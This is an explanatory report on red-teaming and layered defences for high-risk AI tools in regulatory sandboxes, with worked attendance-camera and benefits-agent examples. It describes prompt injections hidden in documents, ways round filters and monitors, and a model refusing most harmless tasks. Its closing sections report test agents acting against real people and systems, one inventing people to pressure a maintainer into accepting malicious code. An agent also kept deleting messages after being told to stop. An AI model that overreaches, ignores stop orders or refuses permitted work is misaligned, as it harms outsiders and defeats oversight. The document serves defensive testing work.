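Testers can have three levels of access. The glossary in the Spanish original of AESIA's guide (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who has the model's architecture, training data and settings, and a black-box attacker as one who sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access is a mixture of the two. In a black-box test of the attendance system, volunteers walk past the cameras and learn only whether a record appears. Grey-box testers might also know which family of models the company uses and see the confidence score for each match. White-box testers would have a copy of the model to experiment on.

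AESIA recommends attacks with black-box, grey-box and white-box access. If the budget covers only ten days of testing, grey-box access is usually the best choice. A black-box tester may spend most of that time finding out things a determined attacker could learn from an employee, while white-box testing needs specialists a small company may be unable to afford. The authority must know which level of access the testers had, because a report of no successful attacks is weak evidence of security if they only saw the login page.

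Either the model's developer or its deployer can carry out red teaming, once or repeatedly, with or without automated tools, according to Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, which took part in real exercises before writing its guidance. In AESIA's public-aid example, the red team builds automated tests that replay known attacks whenever the blue team changes the model. These tests take little effort and catch the common case in which a fix reintroduces an old vulnerability, but someone still has to think of new attacks.

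A mix of automated and manual testing suits the attendance system. A program can alter thousands of stored photographs overnight and show which patterns cause the model to fail. People then have to try the promising ones in front of a camera, because a pattern that works in a stored photograph may fail on a creased shirt in a badly lit corridor. The provider should tell the authority which tools and versions it used, and how many hours skilled people spent on attacks that no tool suggested.

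### Attack, repair, retest

During the attacks, the testers log every attempt, including failed ones, with the system version and the result. Someone also has to establish what really happened. At the office door this is easy, because a person can write down who walked in and the team can compare that list with the system's records.

Grading a language-model application is harder, and *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, a survey of red-teaming research, treats it as a separate component of the process. Scale AI's graders judge the request before they read the answer, because a request looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous than when it is harmless. They also score the conversation as a whole, since an attacker can split a prohibited task into pieces that each look harmless. If another AI model does the grading, people should check a sample of its grades.

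In the first round of the attendance test, 30 volunteers each try ten times to pass as a colleague, and 21 of the 300 attempts (7%) succeed. The cameras miss 16 of 4,000 ordinary arrivals and departures (0.4%), which is within the limit. The red team swaps the labels of 20 employees in a copy of the training data, and the company's checks catch 17. The testers also try to tell whether each of 100 people had photographs in the training data. Half of them did, and the testers get 54 right, about what guessing would achieve.

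The authority should be able to read the raw logs and regrade a sample itself. If it disagrees with the provider on eight results out of 50, the criteria were too vague and the reported rate is unreliable. Ideally, an official also attends a session, since that is the simplest way to find out whether the attackers are making a serious effort.

The company now repairs the system by correcting how it checks labels, requiring two cameras to agree before the system records anyone, and sending uncertain matches to a person. As with the hiring tool, the retest should include the old attacks, new attacks by testers who have studied the repair, and ordinary use. Only the test of ordinary use would reveal that the two-camera rule had doubled the number of employees the system misses.

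### What a clean result is worth

Even if none of the 300 original attacks works after the repair, the true success rate may be above zero, because the attacks could have failed by chance.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. If 300 attempts all fail, the bound is about 1%, so one attack in a hundred could still succeed. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures.

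Attackers can try more than once, so a success rate of 1% per attempt gives them a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100). An employee who tried once every working day would probably get through within five months. An attacker who can send inputs over the internet might make 100 attempts in a minute, which is why AESIA recommends limiting the number of queries from each source, with alarms and blocking.

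This assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are in red teaming. If the 300 attempts consist of ten ideas, each tried 30 times, and every idea either always works or never does, the team has tested only ten things. The upper bound is then 26% of ideas, not 1% of attempts. The effective number of tests is usually somewhere between ten and 300, because lighting, posture and faces vary. Repetition is also useful with language models, which may fail to follow an instruction nine times and follow it on the tenth.

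Adaptive attackers violate the assumption more seriously because they use what they learned from the last attempt to choose the next. Suppose the red team makes another 300 attempts on the repaired attendance system, adapting its approach as it goes. The first 288 fail. Then a tester finds a combination of clothing and walking angle that fools both cameras, and nine of the remaining 12 attempts succeed. The overall success rate is 3%, but it was zero before the discovery and 75% afterwards, and the next employee who hears about the trick starts at 75%. If the exercise had stopped at attempt 288, the formula would have given a reassuring upper bound of about 1%.

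So the bound applies only to further attempts of the kind these testers made, and not to future attackers, because nobody can draw a random sample of them. An authority should still ask for the attack success rate, but it should also ask how many different ideas the testers tried, how long the first success took, and how often the best attack works when they repeat it.

### What goes in the report

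AESIA's minimum list for technical documentation covers the security plan, assets and actors, and vulnerabilities with their controls. It doesn't include how often attacks succeeded. This omission is serious because the authority could receive a complete file on the attendance system and still not know whether the controls work.

A useful test report would give the version tested, the testers' access and hours, the number of distinct attacks, the attempts and successes before and after the repair, and the effect on honest users. It would also list each remaining weakness, with the person responsible and a deadline. For the attendance system, the report would have to state that the repaired version missed its 1% limit. The company can then redesign the system and go through another round of testing.

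The company will need two versions of this report. The full version, with enough detail to reproduce each attack, should go only to the company's engineers and the authority. AESIA also wants the instruction manual to inform deployers about possible attacks and the controls against them, but a manual describing the clothing that caused errors would soon circulate among the staff. It is enough to tell the employer that patterned clothing can cause errors and what the warning signs are.

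The work continues after the report. In AESIA's attendance example, the provider runs automated scans on every new release and whenever it adds training data, reviews security every quarter and commissions an outside audit every year. AI-specific penetration tests with adversarial attacks continue at regular intervals after the system goes into use. Those tests should include the attacks that succeeded in the sandbox.

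### Where the Spanish guide falls behind

AESIA's basic method of listing assets, matching them to vulnerabilities and testing the controls is still sound, but some of its technical advice is out of date. Its recommended defences against evasion attacks include defensive distillation, a training method meant to make a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2016 that stronger attacks almost always defeated this defence. The two techniques AESIA chooses against patterned shirts come from papers published in 2017 and 2019. AESIA also refers readers to a 2019 NIST draft for the state of the art in attacks, and takes its definition of general-purpose AI from a draft of the AI Act rather than the adopted text.

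Such references matter because the field is so active. In a presentation, Vassilev counts more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. AESIA acknowledges the problem and promises regular updates, including one to reflect the Digital Omnibus.

The guide is least detailed on language models. It refers readers to OWASP's list of the ten main risks instead of explaining prompt injection or discussing agents, which are applications that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Several of its controls also suit language models poorly. It suggests flagging inputs outside the range of the training data, which is fairly easy for a form full of numbers but harder for an instruction hidden in a CV, because the instruction is ordinary, fluent prose. It advises against widely known models because attackers can practise on them, but most small companies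 that build on a language model buy it from one of a few large suppliers. It also recommends that the public not enter data directly unless strictly necessary, which doesn't help when a tool's purpose is to read what the public sends.

NIST's classification is a better starting point for such applications. In it, Vassilev and colleagues list hidden instructions, which they call indirect prompt injection, as a way to disrupt a system, corrupt its results or breach privacy. They also include attacks on the resources connected to a model, and they describe common defences and their limits. However, they don't lay out a timetable for an exercise.

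In May 2026, a NIST manager expected to publish a cybersecurity profile for AI that summer, along with sets of controls for different kinds of AI system, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). CIO Dive reported that NIST has also asked the public how to measure and improve the security of AI agents.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides red teaming into four areas: the model, the implementation around it, the infrastructure, and behaviour while the application is running. For the hiring tool, these would mean testing whether the model obeys hidden instructions, whether the filters and permissions limit the damage if it does, whether an attacker can reach the servers, and what happens when recruiters use the tool all day. According to the security company NeuralTrust, a newer OWASP manual has eight phases, starting with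 planning and scoping. OWASP's AI Exchange has a separate chapter on testing predictive systems, such as the attendance cameras.

A provider could therefore use AESIA's guide for the inventory and documentation, NIST's classification for the list of attacks, and OWASP's guides for the exercise. If the application is an agent, the provider should make two changes to AESIA's method. It should include the agent in the list of actors, with its own permissions, because the agent can read files and send messages much as an employee can. The graders should also check what the agent did, not only what it wrote, because an agent may send an email in response to an injected instruction and then decline the instruction in its reply.

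None of this guidance is binding. AESIA offers its guides for use until harmonised standards are available. The relevant European standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers cybersecurity specifications for AI systems and is still a draft, dated May 2026.

### Who should do the testing

The provider's own staff know the system best and can attack it every week, but they would be criticising their colleagues' work and would like to launch on time. In AESIA's public-aid example, the blue and red teams both belong to the provider, a small company whose staff each have several roles. The same engineer could easily build a filter and then test it, and people are poor at finding holes in their own reasoning.

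An outside firm brings fresh ideas and experience with other systems. But the provider chooses and pays the firm, and a firm that finds too much may not get the next contract. The sandbox can reduce this pressure to find less. The authority could approve the testers, the fee could be independent of the result, and the testers could send their report to the authority and the provider on the same day. The provider could then add comments but not remove findings.

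The authority has the least reason to favour the product, but it has a different conflict of interest. Baldini and Francis, in *AI Regulatory Sandboxes between the AI Act and the GDPR*, expect authorities to advise participants on which security measures are adequate. An authority that recommended the two-camera rule might be slow to notice that the rule doesn't work. If the authority supplies testers, they should be separate from the officials who gave the advice.

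At least two authorities would supervise the attendance system. Baldini and Francis point out that the security of a high-risk system that processes personal data falls under both Article 15 of the AI Act and Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which different authorities enforce. They see joint guidance as one of the sandbox's main benefits. It would be particularly useful here because Spain's data protection authority has taken a strict view of biometric clocking-in since 2023. The company should find out whether it may use facial recognition at all before it pays for red teaming.

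Most small providers would probably do best to have their own staff run the routine attacks and hire outsiders for the round the authority will rely on. The authority can then concentrate on the criteria, the logs and a sample of the grading. It should not give a favourable report at the end of the sandbox to a tool that can seriously harm people if no outsider has attacked it.

Outside testers will see personal data, trade secrets and working attacks. AESIA recommends that contracts with suppliers include clauses on confidentiality, audits and deadlines for repairing critical vulnerabilities, and similar clauses would suit a contract with testers. The contract should also cover weaknesses in components that other companies use. If a flaw is in a face-recognition model that the provider bought, the supplier's other customers may have it too, so a confidentiality clause shouldn't prevent anyone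 from warning the supplier.

Testers also need their own legal protection, because the sandbox's relief from fines covers participating providers. Under the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, breaking into a computer system is an offence only if the intruder acts "without right", so testers depend on the owner's permission. It should be in writing and list the systems they may test, the dates and the permitted methods. The provider can't give permission for everything, because the cameras may run on the employer's network and the software on a cloud company's servers. A language model's supplier may also suspend accounts that send it attacks. The employer, the cloud company and the model's supplier each have to agree before the test starts.

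The volunteers need protection too. Employees may find it hard to refuse when their employer asks to use their faces, so paid outsiders are a better choice for tests away from the workplace. If employees do take part, the employer should promise in writing not to discipline them for it, because a volunteer who manages to clock in an absent colleague has done what the system is supposed to prevent.

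## What are the layers of a safety-by-design defence, and how is each tested?

The repairs to the attendance system used only a few of the possible safeguards. A fuller defence has seven layers, listed here roughly in the order a risk would reach them: limits on purpose and autonomy; control of training data and suppliers; model training; screening of inputs and outputs; narrow permissions; human review; and the logs, alerts, shutdown and recovery procedures that limit the damage when the other layers fail.

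This section's example is a hypothetical tool for a regional housing-benefit office. Claimants upload payslips, tenancy agreements and letters. A language model extracts the facts, compares them with the rules, and drafts a recommendation and a reply for a caseworker. The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers eligibility for public benefits. A claimant might hide an instruction in a payslip to get a larger payment, and a stranger might try to obtain someone else's file. Even without an attacker, the tool could misread an irregular income and recommend refusal for a family that qualifies. Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm without an attacker when it used averaged yearly income to claim unlawful debts from hundreds of thousands of people.

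### Limits on purpose and autonomy

The surest way to stop the tool from making wrong payments is to give it no means of paying. Article 9 puts this kind of design measure ahead of controls and warnings.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to restrict an agent. In the simplest, the model only translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees what those actions return. A customer-service chatbot of this kind might only fetch a link to the last order or point to the password settings. The benefits office could use this design for general enquiries, but not for the claims tool, which has to read what claimants send. The limit there has to be on what the tool can do after reading. It can draft recommendations and letters, but it cannot pay, refuse or send anything.

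Such limits tend to erode. An office with a backlog may start accepting drafts in bulk, so that a tool that officially only recommends is in practice deciding claims. Permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and nothing in the final request looks wrong.

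A supervisor should ask for a list of actions the tool cannot take and watch someone try each one using the tool's account. The supervisor should also ask how often caseworkers change a recommendation. If caseworkers accept 998 out of 1,000, either the recommendations are excellent or the caseworkers are not checking them.

### Training data and suppliers

Some problems are in the application before it handles its first claim. If the provider trained the tool on ten years of the office's decisions, and caseworkers had been more suspicious of tenancy agreements from certain neighbourhoods, the tool would probably reproduce that pattern. A later filter would be unlikely to catch it, because the recommendations would look like the office's usual ones. Controlling data and suppliers can also keep out components with hidden faults and records that someone has tampered with.

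This layer often fails because the provider has too little information about its supply chain. A small company that buys its language model knows little about the training data, and the supplier may replace the model without changing the product's name.

The evidence to request is mostly records, including the source of each dataset, who could alter it, the exact model version and the notice the supplier must give before changing the model. Records alone don't show that the controls work, so the red team should plant altered cases in a copy of the training data, as it did with the attendance labels, and count how many the provider's checks find. The provider should also rerun a fixed set of test claims whenever the model changes.

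### Model training

Developers train language models to give instructions inside a document less authority than instructions from the user. This works much better than it used to. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with no other defence, each on 949 tasks with planted injections. The attack succeeded in 36.1% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also had a low rate (2.1%), but it completed barely a quarter of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions.

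GPT-5.5's score of zero offers limited reassurance because the attacks came from a fixed benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that large-scale adaptive red teaming has found successful attacks on every frontier model it has covered. A defence must also let legitimate work through, since a benefits tool that refused half of all honest claims would be useless. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the same environment as GPT-5.5, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

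A supervisor therefore needs both the attack success rate and the refusal rate for the exact model version, measured on documents like those the office receives. It is also useful to test whether changes in wording affect the output. AESIA's robustness guide (2025) gives the example of a system that detects false complaints, where small changes in the text should not flip the classification. The claims tool should likewise give the same recommendation whether the same facts come in a lawyer's letter or in a note full of spelling mistakes.

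### Screening inputs and outputs

An input filter scans claimants' uploads for hidden instructions, and an output filter scans the system's responses for information that shouldn't be disclosed, such as another person's bank details. Filters are cheap, can be added late, and catch crude attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that filters make attacks harder because an attacker must fool both the model and the filter. But filters can misclassify text, and an attacker can keep rewording an attack until the filter misses it.

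Filters also flag documents from honest people, and when attacks are rare, these false alarms outnumber the correct ones. Suppose the office receives 100,000 documents a year and 100 of them contain a hidden instruction. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other documents will raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. If a flag delays payment by three weeks, the filter delays payment to about ten honest claimants for each attack it catches.

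The provider should report both error rates by language and document type, and explain what happens to flagged claims. It should also let the red team see the filter's responses during the attack, since a real attacker may be able to infer them from which claims are delayed.

### Narrow permissions and secure architectures

If a filter stops 99% of attempts to make the tool email a file to a stranger, an attacker can still look for the other 1%. No such attack can succeed through claimants' documents if the part of the tool that reads them has no access to email and nothing it reads can make another part send one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base all their designs on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted material, it must be impossible for that material to trigger a consequential action.

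Ordinary permissions give partial protection. For example, the claims tool might be able to open only the current claim's file. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, tested a gateway that checks each action an agent proposes. It allows messages and payments only to destinations that the user named or that are in the organisation's directory, and it allows risky actions such as deletion only if the user's request contains a matching word. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted injections. The gateway blocked 523 of the 588 attacks that needed an action with side effects (88.9%) and left 91 of 97 ordinary tasks unaffected. One of the attacks it missed sent a phishing link to a genuine colleague, because the rules checked messages' destinations but not their content. The researchers replayed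 prepared actions, so the test doesn't show how a live agent would respond to being blocked.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates trusted instructions from untrusted data more thoroughly. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its main parts, which would work like this in the benefits office:

1. A caseworker asks the tool to check a claim and draft a reply. A planning model sees this request but none of the claimant's documents. It writes a short program that opens the documents, extracts income and rent, compares them with the limits and saves a draft.
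2. A quarantined model reads the documents and supplies the income and rent. It has no tools, and the planning model never sees its answers.
3. Conventional software runs the program. It tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every action, for example that nothing from one claimant's file goes into a letter to another.

A payslip may contain an instruction to send every file to an outside address. Even if the quarantined model's output follows that instruction, no files are sent, because the model can't send anything and the program has no step that does.

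The payslip can still make the quarantined model report a false income. A forged payslip would do the same, so the office needs to check incomes against tax records anyway. An attacker may also be able to influence which of the planned steps the program takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, and a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could lead the agent to a malicious website. Two extra checks, including a second model that verified what the first had seen, did not reliably stop such attacks. If the claims program has a branch that fast-tracks people facing eviction, a false eviction notice will steer a claim into it.

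A system can also be insecure even when each of its agents is protected. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected a database agent, a coordinating agent and a notification agent, each with its own CaMeL protection, and planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents handled the instruction as untrusted data, but the coordinator then pasted it into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. To prevent this, the researchers pass untrusted values between agents through a separate channel. In their larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with individually protected agents and never with the separate channel.

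Other designs build on the same separation. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds checks on the whole plan before any of it runs, so it can enforce rules about order, such as sending no refusal letter before a caseworker has decided. FIDES, a Microsoft system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels all data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. Anything the agent derives from several sources takes the most restrictive of their labels. FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but practical attacks got through when the policy checks were off. The authority therefore learns very little from a provider's claim to use FIDES or CaMeL until it has read the policies.

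These designs make agents less useful, though by how much depends on the model and the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of up to 30% of task completion on AgentDojo. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The computer-using version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Better models will probably reduce the loss further. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a study of how to arrange agents and their tools, concludes that system design alone can recover only some of the lost usefulness.

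The loss is greatest when an agent can't know its next step until it has read something untrusted. Benefit claims are fairly well suited to these designs, because a routine claim goes through the same steps whatever the documents contain. Unusual claims can go to a caseworker, who would have to look at them anyway.

Enforced policies also reduce how often an agent must ask a person for approval, a benefit that completion rates don't show. Many agents ask before every consequential action, but an agent with enforced policies needs to ask only when an action might break one. In tests by Kolluri and colleagues with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. Their own agent, which plans around the policies, finished 59.1% of tasks without asking anyone, compared with 24.3% for the ordinary agent. They warn that this replaces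 human approval only as a defence against attacks; it doesn't stop a model from misreading a tenancy agreement, for example.

To test this layer, the red team should assume that the quarantined model is already compromised. The testers replace it with one that returns whatever they choose, then check which actions the system takes. Any action outside the plan is a design fault, however unlikely the attack that would cause it.

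### Human review

A caseworker can catch mistakes that no permission rule covers, such as a recommendation that applies the income limit correctly but ignores a disability. However, people often follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. In 12 of 40 cases, the suggestion was deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

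People who approve an agent's actions also get tired of being asked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

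Letting people set rules for an agent in advance doesn't necessarily improve protection against overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who wrote standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved each action separately. Most of their rules just told the agent to ask for approval, and participants approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under standing rules.

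What the reviewer sees matters a great deal. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
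| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The advantage of the last display over the full log could be due to chance. Even with the best display, volunteers who had only 12 decisions to make approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Human overseers don't always over-trust AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the degree of over-trust seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, all of which an office can change. In a policy brief, Walter (2023) reports an experiment in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants spot the bias. In a European Commission study, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. EU Policy Lab (2024)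 says that they largely ignored the advice, in line with their own prejudices, and EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

This is a reply to the charge of over-trust, but it hardly shows that oversight works, because reviewers who ignore good and bad advice alike don't protect anyone from the bad advice. Overruling a machine may even make things worse. Walter cites research finding that American judges would have imprisoned considerably fewer people, with no loss of public safety, if they had followed the algorithm's recommendations.

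Human review is best treated as another layer whose miss rate has to be measured. That rate will depend on staffing as much as on software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls oversight an organisational design problem before an interface one. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), how closely software practitioners monitored agents varied with their trust in the agents, the time they had and how tired they were. A caseworker with 60 claims in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, but one with 200 has less than two and a half, and a better display will not make up for the lost time.

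The best evidence comes from planted errors. The office adds claims to the ordinary queue for which the correct answer is known and the tool's recommendation is wrong. It tells staff that this will happen but not when, and counts how many of the errors they catch. It should count wrong refusals and wrong awards separately, and compare the first hour of a shift with the last. It also needs a comparison group that decides the same claims without the tool, because otherwise it cannot tell whether the tool has made the caseworkers better or worse.

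### Logs, alerts, shutdown and recovery

The last layer does not protect the first person the tool harms, but it can limit wrongful refusals to four instead of four thousand. This requires someone to notice the pattern, stop the tool and find everyone it affected.

A log is of little use if it only contains the agent's own account of its work. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the actions an agent takes and traces which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their tests. When they also let it block actions, the rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. In *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe a shared test platform they built in Finland, which keeps approval decisions and audit logs as evidence that other projects can reuse. A benefits authority would want the same kinds of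 records when a claimant appeals.

The off switch must not depend on the agent following instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. In the benefits office, the switch should be outside the tool and cut off its access to claim files. AESIA also wants high-risk systems to be able to stop in a controlled way when they operate outside set limits. For example, the claims tool might pause if the share of claims it recommends refusing doubles within a week.

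Stopping the tool isn't safe in itself, because claimants still need their payments to cover rent. If the office has let go of the staff who used to process claims, it can't in practice switch the tool off, even if its manual includes a shutdown procedure. The supervisor should ask for an unannounced drill. Someone plants a fault, and the authority records how long staff take to notice it, stop the tool and find every affected claim, and whether they can then process the queue by hand.

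### Testing the layers together

A provider's defence could be weak even if every layer does well in testing. The three layers described earlier each missed 10% of attacks, and together they let through only one in 1,000 because they were independent.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness all three layers share. For example, the model, the input filter and the automatic monitor might all run on the same underlying language model, which handles some language badly. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so each must miss another 5% for reasons of its own. That is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, of the attacks that don't use the shared weakness. If these other misses are independent, the share that gets through is

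0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501.

About 50 attacks in 1,000 now succeed instead of one, although no layer has become any worse. A fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the figure at about 50. A cruder fourth layer that misses 30% of attacks, independently of the others, would reduce it to about 15. A provider with money for one more safeguard should usually buy a different kind rather than a better version of what it has.

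Testing each layer separately can't reveal this problem. If the red team sends 200 attacks to each layer, it will see about 20 misses per layer whether the layers share a weakness or fail independently. If it sends the same 200 attacks to all three and records every layer's verdict, it should expect about ten attacks to get past all of them when the weakness is shared, and probably none when failures are independent. During this test, the layers have to record their verdicts without blocking anything, because otherwise an attack blocked by one layer never reaches the next.

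Ali and colleagues found that the benefit of combining two identity checks depended on whether the faults they detect occurred together. One check examined the credential that came with a request, and the other examined whether the software handling it had been altered. In their main set of synthetic attacks, every bad credential came with altered software. Each check blocked the same eight additional attacks, and using both blocked no more. When they generated attacks in which the two faults occurred independently, over ten datasets, the checks separately stopped 61 and 58 of the 92 attacks that had passed the earlier layers, and together they stopped all 92. But 46.6% of the prompt injections in the main set still succeeded with every layer switched on. The only warning sign in these requests was a raised score for some kinds of risk, which didn't lift the total above the threshold for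 blocking. A stricter threshold would have stopped more attacks but refused many more legitimate requests. The researchers invented the data, so these figures are not estimates of real attack rates.

Layers can also weaken each other. A caseworker who knows that a filter has screened a document may read it less carefully, and an attacker may learn from the permission layer's error messages what to change. So after the recorded test, adaptive attackers should attack the complete system, including real caseworkers at the final step. Testers can also switch off one layer at a time. If removing a layer changes nothing, either the layer is redundant or the test included none of the attacks it was meant to stop.

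### Sample conditions for the benefits tool

*The conditions below are an illustration. The numbers are invented, no authority has adopted them, and a real sandbox plan would also need the legal safeguards for live testing.*

**Entry: before testing starts**

1. The provider lists every action the tool can take. Paying, refusing and sending letters are not among them.
2. The provider names the model version, the datasets and the suppliers. The model's supplier agrees to give 30 days' notice of any change.
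3. The model that reads claimants' documents has no tools, and the authority has read the policies that govern every other part.
4. The provider, the office and the authority sign and date the exit thresholds.
5. The office shows that it has the staff to process all claims by hand for two weeks.

**Test: made-up claims first, then a limited live trial**

6. Outside testers submit 400 doctored documents based on at least 40 different ideas, while every layer records its verdict on each. They then spend ten days attacking the complete system and adapting to what they find.
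7. The testers replace the document-reading model with one they control and try to cause actions outside the plan.
8. Over four weeks, caseworkers receive 100 planted errors, half of them wrongful refusals and half wrongful awards. A comparison group decides the same claims without the tool.
9. The authority holds one unannounced shutdown drill.
10. The live trial starts only when the tool has met conditions 11 to 14 on made-up claims. It stops at once if one claimant's data reaches another.

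**Exit: what the authority needs for a favourable report**

11. No attack caused an action outside the plan or disclosed another person's data.
12. At most four of the 400 doctored documents led to a wrong decision after human review. The authority judges the adaptive attacks separately, by how long the first success took and how reliably testers could repeat it.
13. Caseworkers caught at least 80% of the planted wrongful refusals, and made no more wrong decisions than the comparison group.
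14. The filters flagged at most 0.5% of honest documents, and no flag delayed a claim by more than two working days. In the drill, staff stopped the tool within 15 minutes and identified every affected claim within one working day.
15. The exit report gives the results for each layer and for the whole system, the version tested and every weakness that remains. A new model or a new tool permission means repeating conditions 6 and 7.

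Condition 11 allows no failures because the architecture is supposed to make those outcomes impossible, so a single failure means the design or its policies are wrong. Condition 12 allows a few failures because no known design stops a document from misleading the model that reads it. If the tool fails only condition 13, the remedy may be to give each caseworker fewer claims without changing the software.

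## What must the test environment guarantee?

The sample conditions for the benefits tool assume that the 400 doctored documents and ten days of attacks will harm nobody outside the test, and that the results will still hold, at least roughly, when the office uses the tool on real claims. The test environment has to guarantee both, and the two aims conflict. Testing with made-up claimants on a disconnected computer is very safe, but made-up claimants don't behave much like the public. Adding a working email account or real claimants makes the test more realistic but also means a failure can hurt someone.

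In 2026, two organisations with far more expertise than most sandbox participants failed to provide the first guarantee.

### Tests that reached real people and systems

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable AI models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no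 resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being careful.

AISI had given the agents the connection they used, so they did not break out of the test environment. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to track the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within its scope, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI responded to the alert much better, stopping every run and isolating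 the machines within an hour.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised three changes. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. It then resumed most of its testing. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default for this kind of exercise.

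Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had the opposite problem, because its environment was supposed to be offline. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude got into real organisations' systems. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. An outside company, Irregular, ran the environment. According to the law firm Lowenstein, neither company knew about the connection until additional monitoring revealed it.

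The first review was also incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the earliest incident dated from April. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The January incident therefore happened about six months before anybody noticed that the machines were online.

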